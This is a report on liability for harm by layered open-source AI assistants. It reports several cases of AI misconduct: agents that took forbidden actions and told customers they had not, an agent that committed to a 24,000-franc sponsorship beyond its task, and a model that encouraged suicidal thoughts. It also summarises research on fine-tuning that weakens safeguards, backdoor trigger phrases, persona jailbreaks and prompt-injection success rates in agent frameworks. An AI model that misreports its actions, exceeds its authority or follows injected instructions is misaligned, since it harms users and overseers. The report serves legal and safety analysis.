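# Who Answers for Harm by Open-Source AI Assistants Built in Layers

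## The layers of an open-source assistant and the people behind them

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks for a person in ordinary language. Almost all current assistants rely on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Some assistants come entirely from one company. Others are assembled from parts made by different people, most of whom have never met. For example, a small business or a hobbyist can download a model, connect it to messages and accounts with free software, add written instructions that give it a character, and offer the result as an app. Together the parts form an assistant stack, and the assistant's behaviour depends on all of them.

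When such an assistant gives dangerous advice or deletes someone's files, the injured person has to find someone other than the assistant to answer for it. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (Li, 2026), written for actuaries, notes that no jurisdiction treats AI agents (assistants that act as well as talk) as legal persons, and the law attributes what they do to their owners. An assistant built in layers has half a dozen contributors and no single owner in that sense.

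### From the model up to the user

The bottom layer is an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. "Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open-source", because some developers withhold the training data or attach restrictive licences. The model developer, typically a company with salaried researchers, picks the training data and trains the model, usually also to refuse certain requests. The developer knows more than anyone about how the model was made, but very little about what happens to it after release, because it receives no usage data from downloaded copies. It can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

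A fine-tuner takes the released model and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to improve its Finnish or to make it refuse less. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that a fine-tuner can modify a working model without knowing how it was built, and that its builders need not know that anyone is fine-tuning it, or why. Some fine-tuners are firms, but many are volunteers who upload their versions to a public repository for free and never learn who uses them.

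Middleware sits between the model and the application. It includes agent frameworks that let a model use tools over many steps, gateways that route requests to one model or another, memory, tool connectors, and skill packages with instructions for particular jobs. The maintainers of a middleware project control its code and default settings. They may be volunteers, employees of a sponsoring company, or a mixture. When people run the software on their own computers, the maintainers see none of the conversations.

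A persona file is ordinary text, such as a character card, a system prompt, or a page on how the assistant should speak and what it should avoid. The software places this text before the conversation, where it serves as standing instructions. Writing a persona file takes no programming. Authors often publish under a pseudonym and without pay, and they don't know which model will use their text or who will talk to the resulting assistant.

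The integrator combines the parts into an application and offers it to others. It chooses the model, the persona and the filters, can usually read the conversation logs, and is normally the only contributor that users pay. The user types messages into the application's interface. An operator configures an agent and runs it for their own purposes, and an operator at home is often also the integrator and the user. These roles describe what people do, and they don't correspond one-to-one with the EU AI Act's categories of provider and deployer.

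### OpenClaw, a partly open stack

OpenClaw, free agent software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, shows how the layers fit together. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read email, manage a calendar and execute commands. By March 2026, according to Li's figures, more than 260,000 people had starred it on the code-hosting site GitHub.

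OpenClaw contains no language model. According to its documentation, the user names a model in a configuration file, in the form "provider/model". One example sends requests through the gateway OpenRouter to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The middleware itself has layers, since OpenClaw's runtime is built on another component, the Pi agent core. A file named SOUL.md holds the assistant's "persona, boundaries, tone", and separate files hold operating instructions and a profile of the user. OpenClaw copies all of these into the system prompt at the start of each session, and the user can edit every one. It loads skills from several folders in a fixed order of precedence, with those in the user's workspace ahead of those that ship with the program. Strangers also write skills, and Li reports that a review of the ClawHub skill marketplace had found 341 malicious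 exploits by February 2026, which had compromised over 9,000 installations.

How open such a stack is depends on the model the user picks. According to a copy of its README from early 2026, OpenClaw supports any model, but the README strongly recommends Opus 4.6, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, partly because it better resists prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads). A user who took that advice ran free software that anyone could inspect on top of a model that only Anthropic could inspect, alter or withdraw. The choice of model matters for responsibility because the developer of a hosted model has a customer, a contract and a running service that it can change, while the developer of downloaded weights may have none of these.

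An argument that rests on OpenClaw's maintainers being unpaid amateurs would have been weaker in September 2026 than in January. In February, on joining OpenAI, Steinberger wrote that the company already sponsored the project. OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation, in July, describes a weekend project that had become a non-profit with a full-time team. The software firm Red Hat also became a sponsor, as Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. By then the project had issued a second major version, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to its installation, memory, skills and security. The code remained free throughout this period.

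### Duty, liability and blame

People who ask who is "responsible" for an assistant may mean different things. One is a duty owed to a regulator before any harm occurs, such as testing a system, documenting it or warning about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes regulation as a set of prescriptions for how those it covers should carry out an activity. A company can break such a duty without hurting anyone, and any fine it pays does not go to a victim. The paper also stresses that these regimes assume whoever bears the duty can foresee and control the risks.

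Liability to a victim arises after the harm and concerns who must make good a particular person's loss. Moral blame is a separate matter. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which people are to blame for a harm when they caused it and their action was faulty. Someone can be liable without meeting that test. Cooper and colleagues mention people whom a society designates as answerable because they are wealthy, hold a senior position or can explain what happened. Someone can also be blameworthy but escape liability, for example because they are anonymous and nobody can find them to sue. The literature does not always separate the two. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* sets out one scheme that groups moral blame and legal liability under "culpability".

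Liability comes in two main forms. Under fault-based liability, of which negligence is the usual example, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Under strict liability for products, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If a kettle's handle snaps and someone is scalded, a negligence claim depends on how carefully the manufacturer designed and checked its kettles. Under strict liability, the manufacturer may have to pay if the handle was defective, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

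Whether fault-based or strict liability should govern AI is disputed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who thinks AI's opacity is less of an obstacle to proving fault than it seems. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that without examining the software. The article also notes that norms of reasonable care in AI are still forming, which makes carelessness hard to show. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, and according to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the large number of people behind algorithmic systems has already prompted arguments for it. Reed and colleagues object that if the whole burden falls on one party, that party becomes liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This objection is stronger when the liable party is a volunteer than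 when it is a company that chose the parts and sells the product.

Contracts have a limited effect on who answers for harm, because in general a contract binds only those who made it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how providers of AI services use standard agreements to disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services. Such a clause can settle whether the provider or its customer bears a loss, but it cannot take away the claim of a third person who never agreed to it. Contracts also don't help divide the loss among contributors who never made one, and in an open stack that may be most of them.

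### Many hands, each with a short view

The underlying difficulty is older than AI, and Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually responded by holding whoever was at the top of the hierarchy responsible or by spreading responsibility over the whole group. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask of each person separately whether their act or omission helped to bring about the outcome (the causal criterion) and whether they acted freely and knowingly (the volitional criterion).

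An assistant stack has no minister at the top, and its contributors belong to no common body that could take collective responsibility. That leaves the individual test Thompson advises, but the test is harder to apply to a stack because it depends partly on what each person knew, and contributors can readily answer that they mostly did not know what the others were doing.

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the problem of many hands to computing and identified it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and an industry that claimed ownership of its software while refusing liability for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the levels at which the problem arises. No single person in a company makes every decision. Separate groups write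 separate modules and bring in outsiders' code, now often open-source. Finished systems depend on other systems, and hardware may be at fault as well as software. Machine learning adds to the problem because a ready-made model built into a product is already the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through such components as a technical problem that people can solve.

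Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point along a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see. Participants generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those people deal with, but often nothing further. Typically no one controls the whole chain. Some contributors supply only supporting services that make no real difference to the outcome, so Cobbe and colleagues do not conclude that everyone is responsible, let alone equally responsible. Reed and colleagues add that a risk can arise from how the parts interact rather than from any single contribution, and may become apparent only in use.

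Cobbe and colleagues had mainly cloud services in mind. In an open stack, the model developer sees less than a cloud provider would, because it has no customer accounts or traffic to watch, while the integrator can see more. *Position is Power* (2025) finds that each organisation in a chain sees only the prompts it added itself, but an integrator who downloads a persona file can read all of it, as well as the framework's source code. The model's weights, however, are billions of numbers, so anyone who wants to know whether the model has become more willing to give medical advice has to test it.

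Outsiders see even less. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched outward from 36 large model providers, gathered over 13,000 public documents, and extracted relationships among about 9,700 actors. They mapped organisations, and their coverage is densest around the big providers, so such a map is most likely to miss volunteers and pseudonymous authors.

### An invented case

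In this fictional case, a small company sells a health-coaching app it assembled from free parts. It runs the model and the framework exactly as it downloaded them, but the model is a volunteer's fine-tune of the developer's original release.

| Layer | Contributor | What the contributor did |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Model developer | Trained the base model and released its weights |
| Fine-tune | Volunteer | Trained the model further, which weakened its refusals, and published the new weights |
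| Middleware | Maintainers of a free framework | Published the framework |
| Persona file | Pseudonymous author | Wrote instructions that include never referring users to a doctor |
| Application | Small company | Combined the parts, switched off the safety filter and sold the app |
| User input | User | Asked about her medication |

The user takes a blood thinner that her doctor prescribed to prevent clots. The assistant tells her to stop taking it. She stops and has a stroke. Her loss is 100,000 euros.

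The developer, the volunteer, the maintainers and the persona author did not know that the app existed. The company knew that its customers would ask about their health and that the filter was off, and it could have read the line about doctors in the persona file. To learn how far the fine-tune had weakened the model's refusals, it would have had to test the model or ask the volunteer.

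## How each layer changes behaviour, and how a cause is traced

In the health-coaching case, the advice to stop taking a blood thinner could have come from the model's weakened refusals, the line in the persona file, the missing filter or a combination of these. Experiments on each layer indicate which explanations are plausible. To find out what happened in a particular conversation, an investigator has to reconstruct it, which is possible only if someone kept the right records.

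### Fine-tuning

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat further on three popular datasets of harmless material, following Meta's official recipe, and gave the model 330 harmful instructions before and after. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%, depending on the dataset. The safeguards were consistently weaker for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects, so a fine-tuner who tested the new model on only one subject could easily have missed the damage.

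Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped somewhat. For another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, it lowered the rate from about 32% to between 20% and 22%, which was still higher than before fine-tuning. An integrator that tests a stranger's fine-tune can expect to catch this sort of accidental damage but may miss sabotage. One version that Qi and colleagues deliberately compromised gave the worst kind of answer to 4% of the test questions, but to 63% when the questions contained a secret phrase.

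In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing like that. If narrow fine-tuning generally did this, we could hardly expect a volunteer to foresee how a new model might behave.

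Later work suggests that the effect is less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. They ran the experiment twice. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, so the same training data affected base models differently. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original study's 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions its researchers had picked afterwards for interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

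The misalignment appeared late in training. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, an earlier saved version had at least 90% of the new skill and no detectable misalignment. A fine-tuner can often avoid the problem by keeping and testing such versions, which is relevant to whether that person took reasonable care.

Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. Misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but the recovery depended largely on the length of the examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations: a hidden "misaligned persona" that training strengthens, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process itself. It also cites evidence that results shift substantially when a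 different judge scores the same answers. An expert who blamed emergent misalignment for a particular harm would have to show it in the model concerned. Weakened refusals are much easier to show, because the expert can put the same harmful requests to the model and its parent.

### Persona files and the user's messages

A persona file changes the computation that produces each answer without changing the model's weights. Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors gave researchers a way to measure such changes. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers average a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, over each of two groups of responses that differ in one trait. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activation space that corresponds to the trait. Researchers can then measure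 how far the model's activations shift in that direction, or push them back.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the average role with the model's default behaviour as a helpful assistant. They call the difference the assistant axis. Persona prompts that other researchers had designed to defeat safeguards produced harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar questions without a persona.

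Those prompts were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary character card may have a much weaker effect. In a broader test, the models first played one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further a role had moved a model from its default, the more often the model tended to give a harmful answer, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role's content also mattered, since "demon" led to more harm than "angel" although both lay about equally far from the default. An investigator would therefore have to test the text of a persona file, because they can't infer much from the presence of a persona alone.

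Users can move a model in the same way without any persona file. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt. The three models stayed close to their default in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

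If a companion app gives such an answer, the persona author is an obvious suspect, but these conversations show that a model can drift into such answers without an added persona. The integrator can also limit how far activations move along the axis, which the persona author can't do because it requires running the weights. When Lu and colleagues did this, harmful answers to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no drop in scores on four tests of ability.

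### Middleware

Researchers call the software around a model a harness or scaffold. It determines which text and tools the model gets, and whether anything checks an action before it happens. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested the harness's effect in a simulated bank. Four open-weight models each handled the same 156 customer cases under five harnesses, and a program checked their actions and messages against the bank's rules.

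Averaged over the four models, the harness made little difference, with between 87% and 92% of cases handled correctly. However, qwen3.8-flash-next was much more sensitive to the harness. It handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the bank's policy and 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, which moved it from last place among the four models to first. Huyut detected no effect for another model. The formal test for such differences between models narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), so Huyut treats them as suggestive. Impatient customers had no clear effect on the number of violations.

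Differences in security can be much larger. For *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) built 128 cases in which an agent doing a harmless job meets a hostile instruction hidden in a file, message or web page. They ran four Chinese models in OpenClaw and in two other free agent frameworks, Nanobot and Hermes, three times per case. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

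| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

With GLM-5.2, an attack was more than four times as likely to succeed in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. The safety ranking of the frameworks also depended on the model, as Hermes was the safest of the three for MiniMax M3 and the least safe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw explicitly identified a security risk in 92% of runs, yet the attack still succeeded in more than half.

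Researchers can sometimes identify the feature responsible. *ClawsBench* (2026) measured an unsafe-action rate of 33% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's own Gemini CLI and 18% in OpenClaw. It traced the gap to Gemini CLI's "fail-open" design, which broadly means that actions go ahead when a safety check doesn't work. A finding like this is more useful to a court than a difference in averages, because it identifies a decision that someone could have made differently.

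*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects overall. The study tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed average safety by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of this decline may have come from the test's design, because the scaffold removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question on, and changing a question's format can by itself move scores by 5 to 20 points. The same scaffold also moved models in opposite directions on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

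Studies of coding agents also find that the model usually matters more than the software around it (the scaffold). In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) leaves out task difficulty and divides up only the differences in ability between systems, attributing 81% to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing. In both studies the model's share is several times the scaffold's.

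A harness can have little effect on average and still change the outcome of a particular case, so its maintainer can't cite the average as proof that it made no difference to a particular victim. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 570 cases in two harnesses and counted a case as a success if at least two of three attempts succeeded. The model succeeded in 75 cases only with one harness and in 59 only with the other. The overall success rates therefore differed by less than three percentage points, but the outcome changed in almost a quarter of the cases. Chance variation between attempts must account for some of these changes.

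### Grok and the company's own diagnosis

Companies sometimes name the faulty layer themselves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to the bot's prompt on 14 May, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish its system prompts and tighten the review. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

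In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that this time xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI blaming an update with "deprecated code".

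Outsiders were less ready to rule out the model as a cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had just told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked xAI what checks it had introduced after May and whether tests before either update had shown warning signs.

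xAI made the model, wrote the prompt and ran the service, so it was answerable whichever layer had failed. In an open stack, a diagnosis like xAI's would shift attention from the model developer to a persona author or an integrator, so the developer would have an interest in making it. The diagnosis may also be incomplete, because an instruction to match the tone of other posts can produce praise for Hitler only if the model follows it that far. To separate the prompt's effect from the model's, someone would have to run the faulty prompt on other models and the previous prompt on the same model.

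### Replaying a conversation with one part changed

The same kind of test works for an assistant stack. An investigator first rebuilds the stack with the same weights, persona file, settings and earlier messages, and checks whether the harmful answer comes back. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one repetition proves little. The investigator repeats the conversation many times and counts the harmful answers, then replaces only one part of the stack and repeats the process.

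An agent that uses tools needs more preparation, because its emails, files and web pages also have to be the same each time. Bai and colleagues therefore recreated the workspace, the stored memory and a set of simulated services before every run.

Suppose that an expert does this for the health-coaching app, with 1,000 replays of each version. The figures are invented.

| Model weights | Line against referring users to a doctor | Safety filter | Replays with advice to stop the medicine |
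|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | Removed | Off | 20 |
| Volunteer's fine-tune | Removed | Off | 150 |
| Original release | Present | Off | 100 |
| Volunteer's fine-tune | Present | Off | 600 |
| Volunteer's fine-tune | Present | On | 30 |

The fourth row shows the app as the company sold it. Going back to the original weights would have prevented 500 of the 600 harmful answers, removing the line in the persona file would have prevented 450, and switching on the filter would have prevented 570. These numbers add up to far more than 600 because many of the harmful answers needed all three conditions, so changing any one of them would have prevented the answer.

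Suppose the filter stays off and the expert wants to know how much the fine-tune contributed. Compared with the original weights and no harmful line, the fine-tune and the line together add 580 harmful answers. The fine-tune alone adds 130, or 22% of the increase. Added to a stack that already has the line, it adds 500, or 86%. Both calculations are correct. The line alone adds 80, so the remaining 370 harmful answers occur only when the two parts are combined. The replay can't determine how to turn these results into shares of the loss.

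Published studies have to make the same choice. *Model or Scaffold?* reports the effects of particular pairings separately, and when its analysis omits those effects, the scaffold's share rises from 14% to 19%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and agent software on medical tasks, also calculates the interaction separately, but includes all of it in the software's "harness share". Maintainers would have good reason to object if a claimant used that figure against them.

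Some parts are also hard to swap in isolation. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compared the same model, Kimi-K2.5, in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a hosted service that Moonshot built on OpenClaw. The risks differed clearly, and the study concludes that the framework is the more plausible explanation. It mentions that the two handle tools, long sequences of steps and permissions differently, so the comparison suggests which layer is responsible but not which feature. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends running at least two models in at least two harnesses, but acknowledges that this shows only correlation and that establishing a cause requires tests that switch one component at a time.

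When several components are passages in one long prompt, removing one does not isolate its effect. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) explains that the removal also changes the effect of the other passages, because the model generates its answer from all of them together. A record of the finished conversation does not show each passage's separate contribution either. OpenClaw has this problem because its system prompt combines several files in this way.

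*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) offers a simpler rule. A behaviour that persists when prompts, roles and rules change probably comes from the foundation, and one that shifts with them probably comes from the layers above. In Huyut's bank, for example, the models often miscounted the days in a 14-day withdrawal period whichever harness they ran in, and a reviewer running on the same model didn't help. The rule is less reliable for behaviour that shifts, because a change that appears with the scaffold can still depend on the model. In Gringras's test, the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less.

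A replay also covers only the assistant's answer. Witnesses and doctors have to address whether the user would have stopped her medicine anyway and whether stopping it caused the stroke.

### Automated failure attribution

An agent may take dozens of steps before something visibly goes wrong, and reading the whole log is slow. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the error. Their usual benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs come from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system, and human experts agreed on the correct answers over several rounds.

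*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced the benchmark in 2025, reported that its best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many of the steps in a log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes models as performing poorly when asked directly for the answer. It investigates whether the models lack the ability or contain the relevant information but fail to express it.

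A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failures and a better way of establishing what caused each one. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one known error and kept only the cases where the error turned success into failure. Real incidents are seldom this clear-cut, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some of the benchmark's cases have more than one acceptable answer.

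These tools could shorten a search, but they aren't accurate enough to serve as evidence of who was at fault. They also cover less than a court would need to know, because they trace a failure only to an "agent", which in these benchmarks means a role within the software, such as a planner or a web searcher. Several roles may run on the same model. In the health-coaching case, the investigator already knows which message contained the bad advice, but still needs a replay to work out how much the weights, the persona file and the missing filter each contributed to it.

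### The records that a replay needs

| Record | What it establishes | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model files | Exactly which weights ran | Integrator or operator; often the public repository |
| Versions and settings of middleware and filters | Which code ran and which checks were on | Integrator or operator |
| The complete text sent to the model | What the persona file, memory and user contributed | Integrator or operator |
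| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, whatever it told the user | Integrator or operator |
| Sampling settings and times | How random the answers were, and what happened in which order | Integrator or operator |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so two people can check that they have the same weights without comparing billions of numbers. Open weights have an advantage here over hosted models, because an expert can still run the same downloaded file years later.

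Tracing a cause requires the log of tool calls as well as the conversation transcript, because the log shows what the agent executed, whatever it told the customer. Huyut found that in 26% of rule violations the agent took the forbidden action and told the customer that it hadn't. Anyone who read only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal. The result is exploratory and relied on two AI judges and a human check.

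Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that courts should treat the interaction log as the main evidence, because it can show where an agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of the paper's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A complete log would show whether the agent had ever proposed the sponsorship to Heyneman. Yao doubts that measurements of a model's internal workings are reliable enough for a court, and that doubt would also apply to the assistant axis. Without a replay, however, the log doesn't show which layer led the agent to depart from its task.

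Srinivasan, writing on the website of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, proposes that the law require a log entry each time one agent hands work to another, giving the agent, its instructions, its output and its developer. The proposal addresses agents that choose other companies' agents while they work, so that no human selects the combination and often nobody records it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, since a log entry for an unknown agent can't be traced to anyone. Part of the technology exists, as the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that researchers provide a "harness card" describing the software around a model, and integrators could keep the same information for each release.

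A logging rule would affect the layers of an open stack unevenly. Maintainers can make their software keep logs by default, but they don't hold the logs it creates on other people's computers. An operator at home can switch logging off or delete the files. A company that sells an app can keep full records, but a health app's records will contain customers' medical details, and the company may be reluctant to produce them without a court order.

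Conversation logs also don't show where a product's parts came from. To trace them, an integrator needs a bill of materials, a list of every model, dataset, software package and persona file in the product, with versions and origins. The list is only as reliable as the information supplied with each part. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and drew family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents. They had to rely on what uploaders entered, and found that descendants' model cards, the pages that describe each model, tended to be shorter and more dependent on templates than their parents' cards. Cen and colleagues, who mapped the organisations behind AI, likewise call the links between contributors "sparsely documented".

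In the health-coaching case, the company could record the hash of the fine-tuned model on the day it downloaded it. The hash would prove which file the app used, but not what the volunteer trained the model on or whether the volunteer ever tested its refusals.

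## What open-source licences shift and what they cannot

Each free part of the health-coaching app came with a licence, in which the owner lets others copy, change and share the work on certain conditions. Most open-source licences contain a disclaimer, in which the contributors refuse responsibility for faults. The disclaimer mainly protects contributors against claims from people who took the work and built on it, though a contributor may assume that it protects against claims from anyone the assistant harms.

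### "As is" clauses

The MIT License is by far the most popular licence on GitHub, according to a book cited in *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025). It provides software "as is", "without warranty of any kind". A warranty is a binding promise about quality, and American sales law adds some warranties to a sale unless the seller disclaims them. The licence also excludes any liability for authors and copyright holders, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Tort law covers negligence and other civil wrongs.

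The Apache License 2.0 has similar terms in three sections. Section 7 disclaims warranties and leaves the recipient "solely responsible" for deciding whether the work is suitable. Under section 8, no contributor is "liable to You" for damages, even for negligence, unless the law requires it or the contributor has agreed to it in writing. The section lists deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of where the law may require liability. Section 9 allows a company that passes the work on to sell its own guarantee, but the company must cover any claims made against other contributors because of that guarantee.

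The Apache License defines "You" as the person or organisation that exercises the licence's permissions. In the health-coaching case, that is the company, which copied the framework, and not the customer, who only used an app. The MIT License has no such definition and refers more broadly to "any claim", but this doesn't protect the maintainers from her claim, because two parties cannot sign away the claim of a third, and she agreed at most to the company's own terms.

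The clause does have an effect between the company and the maintainers. If the customer recovers her 100,000 euros from the company, and the company then tries to get some of it back from the maintainers, they can point to the disclaimer. The company can hardly reject the disclaimer while relying on the same licence for its right to copy the code. Someone who installs free agent software at home is in a similar position to the company. If the agent deletes her files, the disclaimer applies to her, but not to a neighbour whom the agent defames by email.

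Even people who accepted a disclaimer may have a claim. Choi reports that American courts have mostly enforced software contracts since the mid-1990s, particularly where the loss is purely financial, and that physical injury is the main exception. EU product liability law does not let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Companies may still gain from an unenforceable clause, because a customer who reads it may not pursue a claim. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) see limited potential in stronger consent rules. They propose voiding problematic terms and penalising the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

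### Licences that restrict use

The permissive MIT and Apache licences allow any use as long as the recipient keeps certain notices. AI developers who want more control can use a licence from the RAIL family (Responsible AI Licenses), which adds a list of forbidden uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes one for the image generator Stable Diffusion that forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Meta's licence for its Llama models as "commercially permissive", but the licence includes an acceptable use policy. The policy for Llama 2 prohibited the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine and law.

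| Licence | Forbidden uses | What someone who shares a copy must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | The copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | None | The licence text, existing notices and a note of changed files |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | A list that includes medical advice | The same restrictions, as an enforceable term |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy | Meta's agreement and a "Built with Llama" notice |

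The last column shows how a restriction is meant to pass from one party to the next. A fine-tuner who publishes a new version of an OpenRAIL-M model may choose other terms for it, but has to include the original restrictions and tell recipients about them. An integrator who downloads the fine-tuned model then accepts the ban on medical advice through the fine-tuner's terms, without dealing with the model developer.

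Restrictions like these conflict with the Open Source Definition, the standard that the non-profit Open Source Initiative uses to decide which licences count as open source. Its sixth criterion bars licences from restricting a program's use in a specific field, such as business or genetic research. The organisation's newer definition for AI keeps this principle by requiring that people be free to use, modify and share the system for any purpose, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise Llama 2 as open source. The EU AI Act has its own test of a free and open-source licence.

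Under this rule, a company that combines dozens of packages need not reconcile dozens of lists of forbidden uses, but authors lose a way to object to harmful uses. Stack Overflow (2022) describes the developers of a free tool that some people used to make non-consensual pornography. The developers felt that their permissive licence did not let them forbid this, so they refused to help such users and banned them from their forums, knowing that those users could still use the software.

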